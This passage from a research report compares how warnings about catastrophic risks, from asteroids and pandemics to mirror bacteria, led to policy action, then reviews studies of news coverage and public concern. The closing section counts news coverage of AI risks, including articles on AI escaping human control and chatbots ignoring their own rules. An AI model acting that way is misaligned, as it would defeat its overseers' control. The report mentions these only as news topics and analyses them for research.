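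Congress rejected most of the cuts. It gave NEO Surveyor $300 million instead of the requested $266.3 million and restored $20 million for the Apophis visit (Kiraly, 2026, *You just saved NASA's budget*). Congress was rescuing missions throughout NASA at the time, so these increases are weak evidence of concern about asteroids. But the support has continued. In May 2026 a congressional committee proposed another $283.7 million for the telescope (AGU, 2026), and NASA was still building it in October (NASA, 2026). China announced plans for its own warning system in July (Jones, 2026, *China announces plan to build early-warning system for dangerous asteroids*).

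### Bioterrorism before and after the anthrax letters

D. A. Henderson was warning about bioterrorism years before preparations for it received a large budget. He was well qualified to do so, having led the World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate smallpox and then held senior posts in the American government. During the 1990s, when doctors and public health officials mostly left the subject to the military and intelligence agencies, he warned that a deliberate outbreak would be a medical emergency. In 1998 he founded a centre at Johns Hopkins University to study bioterrorism. Its staff helped run Dark Winter, an exercise in which senior officials had to respond to a simulated smallpox attack on the United States.

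Disturbing cases involving biological and chemical weapons had already come to light. In 1984 members of a religious cult in Oregon put salmonella in restaurant food and made 751 people ill. After the Cold War, American officials learned that the Soviet Union had secretly built a huge biological weapons programme. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to spread botulinum toxin, and in 1995 it killed 12 people on the Tokyo subway with nerve gas.

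These events had some influence. Defense Secretary William Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television to show that the same amount of anthrax could threaten a city. President Clinton took an interest in the threat after reading a novel about a biological attack, and in 1999 the government started a national stockpile of medicines. But the experts whom Schoch-Spana and colleagues interviewed remembered struggling to get politicians to listen.

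In autumn 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to two senators and several news organisations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. One interviewee thought the letters did more to raise awareness than all his own efforts. Another said that he had struggled to get appointments with senior congressional staff before 11 September, but that members of Congress began contacting him on 12 September.

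The anthrax letters were mailed after that date. The attacks on New York and Washington had already made officials receptive to warnings about terrorism, so we can't separate the effect of the letters from that of the attacks. The letters might have had much less influence in an ordinary year, as the Oregon poisoning did.

In 2004 Congress passed the Project BioShield Act, which set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy drugs and vaccines. A 2006 law created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) to help companies develop them. Annual spending on civilian biodefence rose from well under $1 billion in 2001 to several billion dollars soon after.

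The new money went mainly towards defences against the kinds of attack people had just seen or could easily picture, such as anthrax or smallpox. Critics objected that the spending drew effort away from HIV, tuberculosis and other diseases that were already killing many people. The public health scholar Victor Sidel also feared that other countries would mistake defensive work for preparation to attack, and build their own weapons. Henderson rejected the idea that preparing for biological weapons meant condoning them.

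### The pandemic plan of 2005

The United States created its first large pandemic programme when there was no pandemic. H5N1 bird flu was spreading through Asian poultry, and about half the people known to have caught it had died. In August 2005 Hurricane Katrina showed how badly the government could handle a disaster. That summer President George W. Bush had read *The Great Influenza*, John Barry's history of the 1918 pandemic, and he told his homeland security adviser that the country needed a plan.

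On 1 November Bush announced a national strategy and asked Congress for $7.1 billion. Congress provided $3.8 billion the next month and another $2.3 billion in 2006. Much of the money paid for vaccine factories and antiviral drugs.

This sequence fits Kingdon's theory of policy windows better than an account in which a disaster alone prompts action. Bird flu supplied the problem, and Katrina made officials afraid of looking unprepared. The White House also had a biodefence staff, which had grown after 2001 because of concern about bioterrorism and could quickly write a strategy for a related danger.

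The commitment faded even though these officials' agencies survived. The government sent out about 85 million high-grade face masks from the national stockpile during the 2009 swine flu outbreak and had replaced few of them by 2020. Annual federal grants for state and local health emergencies fell from about $940 million in the early 2000s to $675 million by 2019. In early 2020 a United Nations official working on health security told Nathan and Hyams that "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late".

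### Preparedness money after COVID-19

COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans and, by the World Health Organization's estimate, about 15 million people worldwide in 2020 and 2021. Congress approved roughly $4.6 trillion for the response and economic relief. Yet the next few years did not bring the largest preparedness programme in history, which suggests that the size of a disaster does not determine how much preparation follows.

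In September 2021 the White House proposed a pandemic preparedness plan that would cost $65 billion over seven to ten years. In March 2022 it asked for $88 billion over five years, mostly for vaccines, tests and treatments. Congress passed neither. In December 2022 Congress created a permanent White House office for pandemics, but by mid-2025 the office had almost no staff. In August 2025 the health department cancelled 22 vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, all using the mRNA technology behind the most widely used American COVID vaccines.

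International funding also fell short. The World Health Organization and the World Bank had estimated that poorer countries would need about $10.5 billion more each year from abroad. Donors initially promised about $2 billion in total to the Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank set up in 2022. In May 2025 governments adopted a pandemic agreement, but it did not commit them to fill the gap.

Existing programmes did better than new ones. BARDA's regular budget rose from about $560 million in 2020 to about $1 billion in 2024, a lasting gain, though tiny compared with the White House's proposals. An agency with an established budget could ask for a modest increase each year, while the new programme needed Congress to approve an enormous sum at once.

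The US passed new laws and created an agency after anthrax killed five people, but did much less after COVID-19 killed a million, so the scale of a disaster can't explain what governments do next. One possible reason is that the anthrax letters were an attack, and both parties could unite against an enemy. Masks, vaccines and school closures had divided Americans by party well before the White House asked for its $65 billion. Many politicians were also tired of emergency spending by then. We can't tell from a single pandemic which of these mattered most.

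Taiwan and South Korea had a different experience from America's. Taiwan created a permanent epidemic command centre after the SARS outbreak of 2003, and South Korea strengthened its disease control agency after an outbreak of MERS, a related illness, in 2015. Both countries were among the quickest to respond to COVID-19. Their earlier outbreaks were frightening but small, which may have left their governments with the money and political goodwill to prepare for another.

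### Large volcanic eruptions

Volcanologists measure an eruption's magnitude by the mass of material it throws out:

magnitude = log₁₀(mass in kilograms) − 7

An eruption of magnitude 7 produces at least 100 billion tonnes of material, and each further step in magnitude means ten times as much. The most recent eruption of at least this size was Tambora, in Indonesia, in 1815. Its sulphur spread around the world and reflected sunlight, and in 1816 harvests failed in Europe and North America. Reagan probably had Tambora in mind when he talked about nuclear winter.

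In *Huge volcanic eruptions*, Cassidy and Mani (2022) estimate a one in six chance of another magnitude 7 eruption this century, based on traces of past eruptions in polar ice. That is about 1 in 550 each year if the risk is constant. Asteroids of around 1 km, which could also disrupt the climate, strike about once in 500,000 years. Cassidy and Mani therefore describe large eruptions as hundreds of times more likely than asteroid and comet impacts.

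The United States spends more on defending against asteroids than on its volcano programme. NASA received $296.7 million for planetary defence in 2024, while the US Geological Survey's volcano programme gets less than $40 million a year. Cassidy and Mani found no coordinated international programme to prepare for the global effects of a large eruption.

Volcanoes have provided plenty of striking images and events. Pinatubo, in the Philippines, cooled the world by about half a degree after it erupted in 1991, and ash from Iceland closed much of Europe's airspace in 2010. Hollywood released two volcano films in 1997, a year before its asteroid films. So vivid events can happen repeatedly without leading to a programme for the largest eruptions.

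Government agencies are responsible for volcanoes too, but their duties are mostly local. Observatories monitor particular volcanoes and warn people nearby about lava, ash and mudflows. Kīlauea destroyed about 700 homes in Hawaii in 2018, and Congress responded the next year with a law authorising $55 million over five years to improve volcano monitoring. Nobody at the US Geological Survey is responsible for feeding people on other continents if an eruption ruins a summer's harvests, and agriculture departments do not usually consider eruptions their responsibility.

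This suggests that having an agency matters less than which part of the danger that agency handles. The evidence is not conclusive, because the remedies also differ. A spacecraft can push an asteroid off course if astronomers find it early enough, but nobody knows how to stop a large eruption. Governments may be more willing to act on a risk they can prevent. They could still prepare for an eruption by monitoring more volcanoes and planning how to share food, and the food plans would also help after a nuclear war or an asteroid impact.

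The American cases also leave it unclear whether agencies sustain concern about a risk or survive because officials are already concerned. NASA's office and BARDA both began after the government had taken an interest in their subjects. The best evidence that an agency has an effect of its own is the alert over the asteroid 2024 YR4, which might not have made the news without NASA's telescopes and its 1% rule.

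## Case histories of feared technologies

The danger from a new technology, unlike that from asteroids or volcanoes, arises only if people build it. Campaigners can therefore ask someone to stop, and the people who understand the danger best are often those building the technology. In five cases since the 1970s, people warned about a technology before it had done the harm they feared. These cases allow a test of the common claim that a warning does best when it comes from insiders (people who work in the field) and asks for something specific.

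### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA from another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people, and he postponed the experiment.

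In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments until someone had assessed the hazards. According to Time's *Doomsday*, these were experiments that used animal tumour viruses and experiments that could make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. The eleven signers included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the basic method and so had a great deal to lose from a pause.

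Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the voluntary moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It lasted until February 1975, when about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and replaced it with graded precautions. The riskier an experiment seemed, the more secure the laboratory had to be, and researchers were to use bacteria too weak to survive outside it. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this scheme into guidelines for the research it funded, with four levels of physical containment from P1 to P4.

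James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 letter but soon turned against the precautions. He said he would rather eat the altered laboratory bacteria than be licked by a neighbour's dog. In *The Doomsday Organism*, Zadeh recounts Watson's complaint that colleagues were putting off research because of dangers nobody could measure.

### The hearings in Cambridge

The public became involved when Harvard planned a laboratory for the riskier experiments in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had often quarrelled with Harvard, learned of the plan from a newspaper, according to *From Controversy to Cure*. On 23 June 1976 he questioned scientists before a packed city hall, asking whether they ever had accidents or showed poor judgment. MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* records him telling them to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning their abbreviations.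 The popular image was of a monster from a laboratory, and The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* quoted a remark that a tiny microorganism could be just as destructive as a full-sized monster.

Scientists from the same universities testified on both sides. Mark Ptashne of Harvard defended the research, while Ruth Hubbard of Harvard and Jonathan King of MIT opposed it. Vellucci wanted a two-year ban. Instead the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium only on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported at the time. The council also asked a board of nine citizens to study the problem.

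The council later extended the halt by three months. The Harvard biologist George Wald supported the extension but called it "largely symbolic" in The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends DNA Experiment Ban*. In February 1977, according to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*, the council accepted the board's advice to let the research continue under special rules and rejected Vellucci's complete ban. This decision created the first local law in the United States on genetic experiments.

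Unlike the NIH guidelines, the law also covered privately funded work. Yet scientists now credit the hearings with helping to make Cambridge a world centre of biotechnology, according to GBH's *Fifty years later Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026). One likely reason is that companies there knew which rules they would face.

Congress considered more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978 but passed none. Many biologists lobbied against them, pointing to new evidence that the weakened laboratory bacteria were very unlikely to cause disease. NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1979. By then, companies were using the technique to make human insulin. The new evidence and the prospect of profit both favoured fewer rules, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

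### Grey goo

The engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, he considered one that needed 1,000 seconds to make a copy. The number of machines would double each time, so after 10 hours, or 36 doublings, there would be

2³⁶ ≈ 69 billion

machines. If they never ran out of materials or energy, they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. Drexler called the danger "gray goo".

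The idea of grey goo became widely known only after Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote about it in Wired magazine in 2000. Joy was an expert on software, not nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules). He suggested giving up research in the most dangerous areas of nanotechnology, genetics and robotics. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) featured a swarm of tiny machines that kills people, and in 2003 newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo, though he later denied using the phrase.

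Specialists disagreed about whether such machines were possible. The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that mechanical fingers would be too fat to place single atoms and that the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that his designs needed no such fingers. But in 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular factories would not need free-roaming, self-copying machines, which weakened the case that goo might arise by accident.

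Governments kept funding the field. In December 2003 the US Congress authorised $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years and ordered a study whose topics were to include self-replicating machines. In Britain, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering considered grey goo too remote to need regulation. Their report recommended safety tests for tiny manufactured particles that people might inhale, a smaller danger with a clearer remedy. A survey for the report found that only 29% of British adults had heard of nanotechnology, so even the famous image of grey goo had not made most people aware of the field.

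### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

In 2008 the European physics laboratory CERN was about to switch on the Large Hadron Collider, which smashes protons together at very high energies. Under some speculative theories, the collisions could create microscopic black holes. Most physicists expected these to evaporate at once, but nobody had observed a black hole evaporate. Critics feared that one might instead sink into the Earth and slowly consume it.

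Walter Wagner, a former radiation safety officer, and the writer Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt the project until a further safety review. Otto Rössler, a German chemist known for his work on chaos theory, took a similar complaint to the European Court of Human Rights. None of them worked in collider physics. Their request was as specific as Berg's, and people could understand the image of a black hole swallowing a planet without explanation.

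CERN's main answer, which did not depend on evaporation, was that the Earth has survived billions of years of cosmic rays, fast particles from space. These have caused about as many collisions like the collider's as running its whole programme a million times would. Critics objected that anything a cosmic ray created would move so fast that it would fly straight through the Earth, while a black hole made by two beams meeting head-on might be slow enough to stay. Physicists replied that white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even fast-moving black holes. Those stars have survived, so such black holes either do not form or do no harm.

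The safety argument for the Large Hadron Collider is strong, although Ord and his colleagues used the collider as their main example of why outsiders should allow for a flaw in any safety argument. CERN employed four of the five people who wrote its 2008 safety review, and outsiders had few independent specialists to consult. Courts declined to intervene. News organisations worldwide covered the start-up in September 2008, and the collider has run for years without producing a detectable black hole.

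### The Year 2000 problem

Many programmers saved storage space by recording years with two digits. A program calculating the age in 2000 of someone born in 1965 might subtract 65 from 00 and get −65. Bob Bemer, an American computer scientist, warned about this in print in 1971 and 1979, and wanted programmers to use four digits instead. Few organisations listened. Changing the habit would have been fairly cheap, but nobody expected to benefit for decades.

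Peter de Jager, a Canadian computer consultant, had more success with his 1993 article "Doomsday 2000". The public came to picture aeroplanes falling from the sky at midnight. Specialists argued about how bad the failures would be, but companies could find out whether they were at risk by setting their programs' clocks forward. In 1998 President Clinton appointed John Koskinen to coordinate repairs across the American government and encourage them elsewhere. Britain had its own coordinating body, and an international centre helped governments share information.

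Y2K repairs cost about $100 billion in the United States alone, by an official estimate. Only minor failures followed, including the loss of data from some American spy satellites for a few days. Sceptics pointed out that countries such as Italy prepared much less and also had little trouble. Defenders of the spending answered that these countries relied less on computers and used software that suppliers had already repaired for other customers. Both points are plausible, so the absence of major failures is weak evidence about how much of the spending was necessary.

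### Mirror bacteria

Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. It would be very hard to make, and most experts think it is 10 to 30 years away.

The danger is that immune systems and the viruses that attack bacteria recognise their targets by molecules fitting together, so they might not work against a mirror microbe. The microbe could not digest much of the food around it, but some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no handedness, and even slow growth might be enough for it to spread. Suppose the ordinary bacteria in a lake double every day and predators eat half of them, so their number stays the same. A mirror bacterium that doubled only once a week but had no predators would increase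 more than a millionfold in 20 weeks, if it had enough food.

Scientists had pointed this out before. Smith's slides, *Opening remarks*, quote a 1992 letter in *Science* that urged anyone synthesising life to consider the matter carefully before starting. That advice had little visible effect. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million in 2019 to a team hoping to build mirror cells. Kate Adamala, a University of Minnesota biochemist on the team, told Zadeh that she had come to see the danger only gradually.

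*Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, December 2024) warned that mirror bacteria might cause lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. Its 38 signers included two Nobel laureates and researchers who had long hoped to create mirror bacteria, and most had at first doubted that the risk was serious. They asked researchers to stop trying to make mirror organisms, funders not to pay for such work, and for steps to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or set of proteins. They wanted no new limits on work with individual mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs.

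The New York Times and The Guardian covered the warning about mirror life, but the bioethicist Laurie Zoloth told Zadeh that she had expected a public outcry and was shocked by its absence. That is one person's impression, but even at a large synthetic biology fair in Paris in October 2025, most people at a talk on mirror life had barely heard of it. Some coverage has continued. For example, CNRS Le Journal published *Alerte à la biologie miroir* in October 2026, and in November *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported on possible ways to detect mirror life.

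Institutions responded more than the public did. The Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy said they would not fund attempts to create mirror organisms, according to ECOticias. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium, and in March 2026 scientific advisers to the UN Secretary-General called for clear "red lines", according to a United Nations University summary of their brief. The warning's signers helped to organise some of this attention. The US National Academies held a workshop on mirror biology at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which brings together many of them.

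Governments have gone less far. The UK government (2025) published experts' advice to distinguish mirror molecules from mirror organisms, but said that it was not government policy. Britain's main public research funder merely added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. In February 2026 Ireland found no sign of a moratorium from major scientific bodies. Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and security at King's College London, told Zadeh that an effective halt would need "something with teeth" and that funders and journals were best placed to enforce it.

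Some specialists doubt the danger. In BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, biochemist David Perrin notes that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics should still work. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas, thinks ordinary organisms would outcompete mirror ones for food. Researchers can test some of these points without making a mirror bacterium, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is offering grants for such experiments.

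### Do insiders with a definite request do best?

| Case | Who warned | Request | Who would bear the cost | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Leading researchers in the field | Pause certain experiments | The researchers, for some months | Full compliance, then federal guidelines |
| Grey goo | Drexler, then a software expert | Give up whole areas of research | Governments, companies and researchers | More funding and a study |
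| Collider black holes | Outsiders to collider physics | Keep the machine off | CERN and the governments funding it | Nothing beyond safety reviews |
| Year 2000 | Computer specialists | Repair the software by a fixed date | Owners of computer systems | Repairs on a huge scale |
| Mirror bacteria | Researchers, some from the field | Do not make them or fund attempts | A small group of researchers | Refusals by funders; few binding rules |

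The three warnings led by insiders with a definite request produced the most action. The collider case shows that a definite request is not enough, since Wagner's was clear. Insiders may do better because outsiders assume that insiders know the subject, and because what insiders ask for hurts their own careers. They can also start without waiting for politicians. Berg's moratorium needed the cooperation of a fairly small profession but did not need a law.

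Grey goo and mirror bacteria are both feared as things that could copy themselves and would have no natural enemies. Grey goo had a catchier name, a bestselling novel and public concern from Prince Charles, but it led to hardly any restraint. Mirror bacteria have attracted much less public interest, yet several funders changed their policies within a year. A vivid image seems to have helped more with news attention than with political action. The evidence also differed, however, because ordinary bacteria already exist and multiply, while many chemists thought the self-replicating machines Drexler described were impossible.

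That difference points to a weakness in the claim about insiders. Specialists may be more willing to join a warning when the evidence for it is good, so the evidence could explain much of the effect credited to insiders. CERN's physicists had a strong answer to the fear of black holes, so they would have had little reason to join Wagner even if they had nothing to lose from stopping the collider.

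### When restraint is cheap

The main rival explanation is that the successful warnings asked people to give up very little. Berg's group wanted a temporary halt to some experiments, and most molecular biology continued. Not making mirror bacteria would mean giving up even less. Sebastian Oehm, who co-wrote the technical report behind the 2024 warning, told BBC Science Focus that mirror bacteria are "not very useful, but very dangerous", while separate mirror molecules are the reverse. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, an essay published on the day of the warning, adds that the field is small and lightly funded. The security organisation NTI gives the lack of practical benefit as a reason for governments to act early. By contrast, stopping the collider would have idled a machine worth billions, and giving up nanotechnology would have meant abandoning a field that governments expected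 to create jobs.

The dispute over mirror ribosomes supports this explanation. The danger and most of the people are the same as for mirror bacteria, but researchers are less willing to give up a valuable tool than an organism they have little use for. A ribosome is the part of a cell that assembles proteins. A mirror version could make useful drugs much faster, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror bacterium. John Glass, one of the signers, warned that it could shorten the expected timetable for making one, while the Chinese biologist Ting Zhu, who has spent a decade trying to build a mirror ribosome, has argued against hasty bans.

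Organisations spent enormous sums on fixing the Year 2000 problem, so cost alone can't determine whether a risk wins attention. A bank that repaired its computers was protecting its own business, would see the benefit on a known date, and had to give up no profitable activity. Bemer's cheaper request had failed in the 1970s, when the people who paid would have gained nothing for decades. It may matter more whether those who bear the cost also expect to benefit, and how soon.

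To separate the two explanations, we need a case in which insiders asked for a large sacrifice. In October 1949 a committee of scientific advisers chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, unanimously advised the American government against an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. Their request was specific, and few people knew more about nuclear weapons. But the Soviet Union had just tested its first atomic bomb, so holding back seemed to risk falling behind an enemy, and other prominent physicists were lobbying for the new weapon. Three months later, President Truman ordered the work to go ahead. Staff at AI companies who ask for a pause face a similar difficulty, because their employers fear losing ground to rivals.

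## Statistical studies of news coverage and public concern

Case histories make it easy to mistake a coincidence for a cause. Coverage of climate change jumped after Hansen testified during the hot summer of 1988, but a single case can't show whether the testimony, the heat or something else caused the jump. A time-series study measures public concern and its possible causes every few months for years, so researchers can check whether they repeatedly rise and fall together. These studies need many polls about the same danger. Most of the evidence is about climate change, because pollsters have asked Americans about global warming since the 1980s but have rarely asked about nuclear winter.

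### What moved American concern about climate change

Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012), in *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, tried to explain why concern rose and fell during the 2000s. According to Gallup polls cited in The Journalist's Resource's summary of the paper, the share of Americans who worried "a great deal" about global warming rose from 26% in 2004 to 41% in 2007. It fell back to 28% by 2010, although scientists had not become less sure of the danger.

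The researchers combined 74 surveys by six polling organisations, which had put 14 different questions to 84,086 people. They couldn't simply average the answers, because wording affects the result. If one pollster finds that 60% of people call warming a serious problem and another finds that 40% call it a major threat, the gap may come entirely from the wording. But if the figures later rise to 66% and 44%, both have grown by a tenth, which suggests that people have become more worried. The researchers therefore used a method devised by the political scientist James Stimson, which compares answers only with other answers to the same question, then merges the changes into a single index. The index had one figure for each of the 36 quarters from 2002 to 2010.

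They then tested which of several influences rose and fell with the index. One was elite cues, the positions of politicians and other leaders, which citizens use to form their own. The table is based on *Political leaders play key role in how worried Americans are* (2012), a news release from Ohio State University.

| Possible influence | What the researchers measured | Link with concern |
|---|---|---|
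| Elite cues | Press statements by members of Congress, votes on climate bills, hearings | Strongest |
| The economy | Output and unemployment | Second strongest |
| News coverage | Amount of coverage | Positive, but coverage mostly followed politicians, advocates and the economy |
| Advocacy | Climate stories in environmental and conservative magazines, and mentions of Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* in The New York Times | Some |
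| Scientific information | Research papers, major reports, popular science articles | None for research papers, small for the others |
| Extreme weather | National measures of unusual weather | None |

Public concern about climate change rose when Democrats in Congress called for action and fell when Republicans voted against environmental bills. The index of concern stayed between about 41 and 45 until 2005 and peaked at about 53 in 2007, while John McCain and other Republican senators were working with Democrats on climate legislation. It fell below 45 by the end of 2008, as Republican opposition grew stronger.

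Several influences changed direction together. The years of cooperation in Congress were also years of economic growth, and Gore's film came out in the middle of them. The financial crisis began just as the parties were moving apart. With only 36 quarters to compare, it is hard to say how much each influence contributed.

The ranking also depends on a technical choice. Concern in one quarter is usually close to concern in the quarter before, so a strict test checks whether politicians' statements help predict concern after accounting for the previous quarter's level. When Brulle and colleagues ran that test, none of the influences remained statistically significant. They left it out of their main results, citing methodologists who argue that it can hide real effects when the causes change slowly. Their choice is defensible, but the evidence for elite cues is weaker than the phrase "strongest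 effect" suggests.

The finding about weather concerns national averages, so it doesn't rule out local effects. A flood may frighten everyone in one town without noticeably changing the national average, and the researchers said that people who live through disruptive weather may change their minds.

Two of the three researchers later extended the series to 2013, using a method that can trace indirect effects, such as a politician's speech leading to news stories that then worry readers. They again found that elite cues and the economy mattered and that scientific information didn't, but this time the weather also had an effect. They warned that 52 quarters were still too few for firm conclusions about causes.

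The economic result has held up less well than the political one. A survey of the same 1,043 Americans in 2008 and 2011 found little evidence that people whose own finances or local economy had suffered became less likely to believe in warming or gave climate policy a lower priority. Loss of belief was instead associated with changes in political cues. The economy may have looked important in the national figures mainly because the recession and the political split happened at about the same time.

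### One public or two

A single index of concern can stay flat while groups within the population move in opposite directions. If a speech makes Democrats four points more worried and Republicans four points less worried, and the parties are equally large, the national figure does not change.

In 1989, 67% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans told Gallup they worried at least a fair amount about global warming. By 2016 the figures were 84% and 40%. *The great divide* (Carmichael, Brulle and Huxster, 2017) therefore uses a separate index of concern for each party, covering 2001 to 2014. Major scientific reports raised concern among Democrats and had no effect on Republicans. Extreme weather did not change concern in either party. When liberal media covered climate change more, Republicans became less concerned, which the paper calls a "boomerang" effect.

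National figures can't show whether the Republicans who became less worried had seen the liberal coverage or had instead heard conservative presenters attacking it. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, found a similar pattern with different data. They used nearly 200 polls to track doubt about climate science from 1986 to 2014, and a computer analysis of news stories to track what each party was telling the public. Messages from Democratic leaders were associated with the changes in doubt, including among Republicans, and they argue that these messages provoked a backlash. They also ran a survey experiment on 3,000 Americans to strengthen the case that the messages were a cause.

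This result seems to conflict with the 2012 finding that Democratic statements increased concern. Both could be true, because worry about warming and doubt about the science are different measures, and a statement that alarms members of one party may irritate members of the other. Either way, the speaker's party seems to matter as well as the message.

*A Cooling Climate for Change* (Guber, 2013) compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 and found that people divided by party on an issue only as they learned about it and became familiar with their leaders' positions. An obscure danger may therefore worry supporters of both parties equally at first. Publicity could raise concern but eventually divide it along party lines by teaching people where their leaders stand.

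### Does news cause concern, or follow it?

Suppose newspapers publish 10 articles about engineered pandemics in February, 50 in March and 60 in April, while the share of people who are worried goes from 30% to 40% to 42%. The articles may have worried people, or editors may have noticed that readers were worried and ordered more articles. Or a laboratory accident in March may have caused both changes, in which case people might have become just as worried if they had only heard about it from friends.

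Checking whether coverage or concern rose first helps only if the measurements are frequent enough. If a senator gives a speech in January, newspapers discuss it in February and worry rises in March, all three fall in the same period of a quarterly index. Even weekly data can mislead, since an editor who expects readers to become interested in a subject will publish before their interest rises. It is also hard to tell whether politicians' statements and votes shape public opinion or follow it, because politicians read polls. Republicans in Congress may have voted against climate bills partly because their voters had already lost interest.

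Choosing publication dates at random is the cleanest way to separate the effect of news coverage from the effects of events and existing public interest. *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas* (King, Schneer and White, 2017) reports an experiment in which 48 mostly small American outlets agreed to do this, with groups of them publishing articles on approved subjects on the chosen dates. Over the following week, Twitter users wrote 13,166 extra posts about the broad policy areas concerned. That equals about 63% of a normal day's discussion, or a rise of roughly 9% across the week.

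News coverage can get people to discuss a subject, even when it comes from only a few small outlets. But a person can post about a danger without becoming more worried about it. Anand, King and colleagues (2025) worked with a major outlet on four experiments about what citizens know and think on subjects including crime and the economy. Their title, *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, indicates that they judged the influence to be limited. News may affect what people talk about more than what they believe.

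### Which AI risks reach the news

For AI, researchers have mostly studied the coverage itself. The largest count that separates extinction and loss of control from other harms is in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). The study collected 42,853 English-language articles published by outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. It used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to identify the 16,312 articles that reported some harm from AI, summarise each harm and sort the summaries into categories. An article could count towards several categories.

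About half of these articles (50.6%) covered harms to society, mainly economic damage and the use of AI to deceive people. A third (32.9%) covered legal matters and rights, such as privacy and discrimination. Existential risks, which included human extinction and loss of control over AI, appeared in 7.2%, or about 1,180 articles. Environmental damage appeared in 1.9%. The articles on existential risks made up less than 3% of all the AI articles collected, including those that reported no harm.

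That figure is approximate because the model often misclassified summaries. Two of the researchers had sorted 1,060 summaries by hand, and GPT-4o scored only 0.60 against their answers, where 1 is perfect. The researchers reported only the categories in which the model had found at least 70% of the right cases, but in some of those, more than a third of the summaries it included were wrong. If the model puts 1,000 summaries in a category and 650 belong there, and those 650 are 70% of the true cases, the real total is about 930, so the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. But they may not cancel equally for every country or kind of outlet, so the finding that right-wing outlets mentioned existential risks in 9.1% of these articles and left-wing outlets in 6.8% could partly reflect such errors.

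Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used broader categories and got much better coding, with a score of 0.90 on 300 hand-sorted examples. They analyzed 12,385 articles from six countries, but the articles came from the same news database and period as the other study's, so the results don't independently confirm it. The table shows the share of each country's articles that reported each kind of harm.

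| Country | Social, economic and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% | 18.9% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.4% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% | 15.4% |

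The differences are real but moderate, and no country's press ignored any of these subjects. In both analyses, most of the links failed because of missing pages, paywalls or other problems, so the results describe free news better than they describe newspapers with many subscribers.

The six-country data has no separate category for extinction, which falls under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", along with chatbots that make mistakes or ignore their own rules. That category appeared in 20.0% of the American articles, but the share about AI catastrophe was much smaller.

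Left-wing and right-wing outlets often covered different risks within the same category. Allaham and colleagues used ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check to sort 69 American outlets from left to right. In the system safety category, left-wing outlets tended to write about unreliable products with weak safeguards, while right-wing outlets wrote about AI destroying humanity or escaping control. Both sides often covered malicious use, which appeared in 43.1% of articles from right-wing outlets and 36.2% from left-wing ones. But right-wing outlets warned that governments would use AI to suppress conservative opinions, while left-wing outlets warned that AI would spread far-right conspiracy theories. Only about 460 of the articles came from right-wing outlets, so a few busy websites could have shaped these results.

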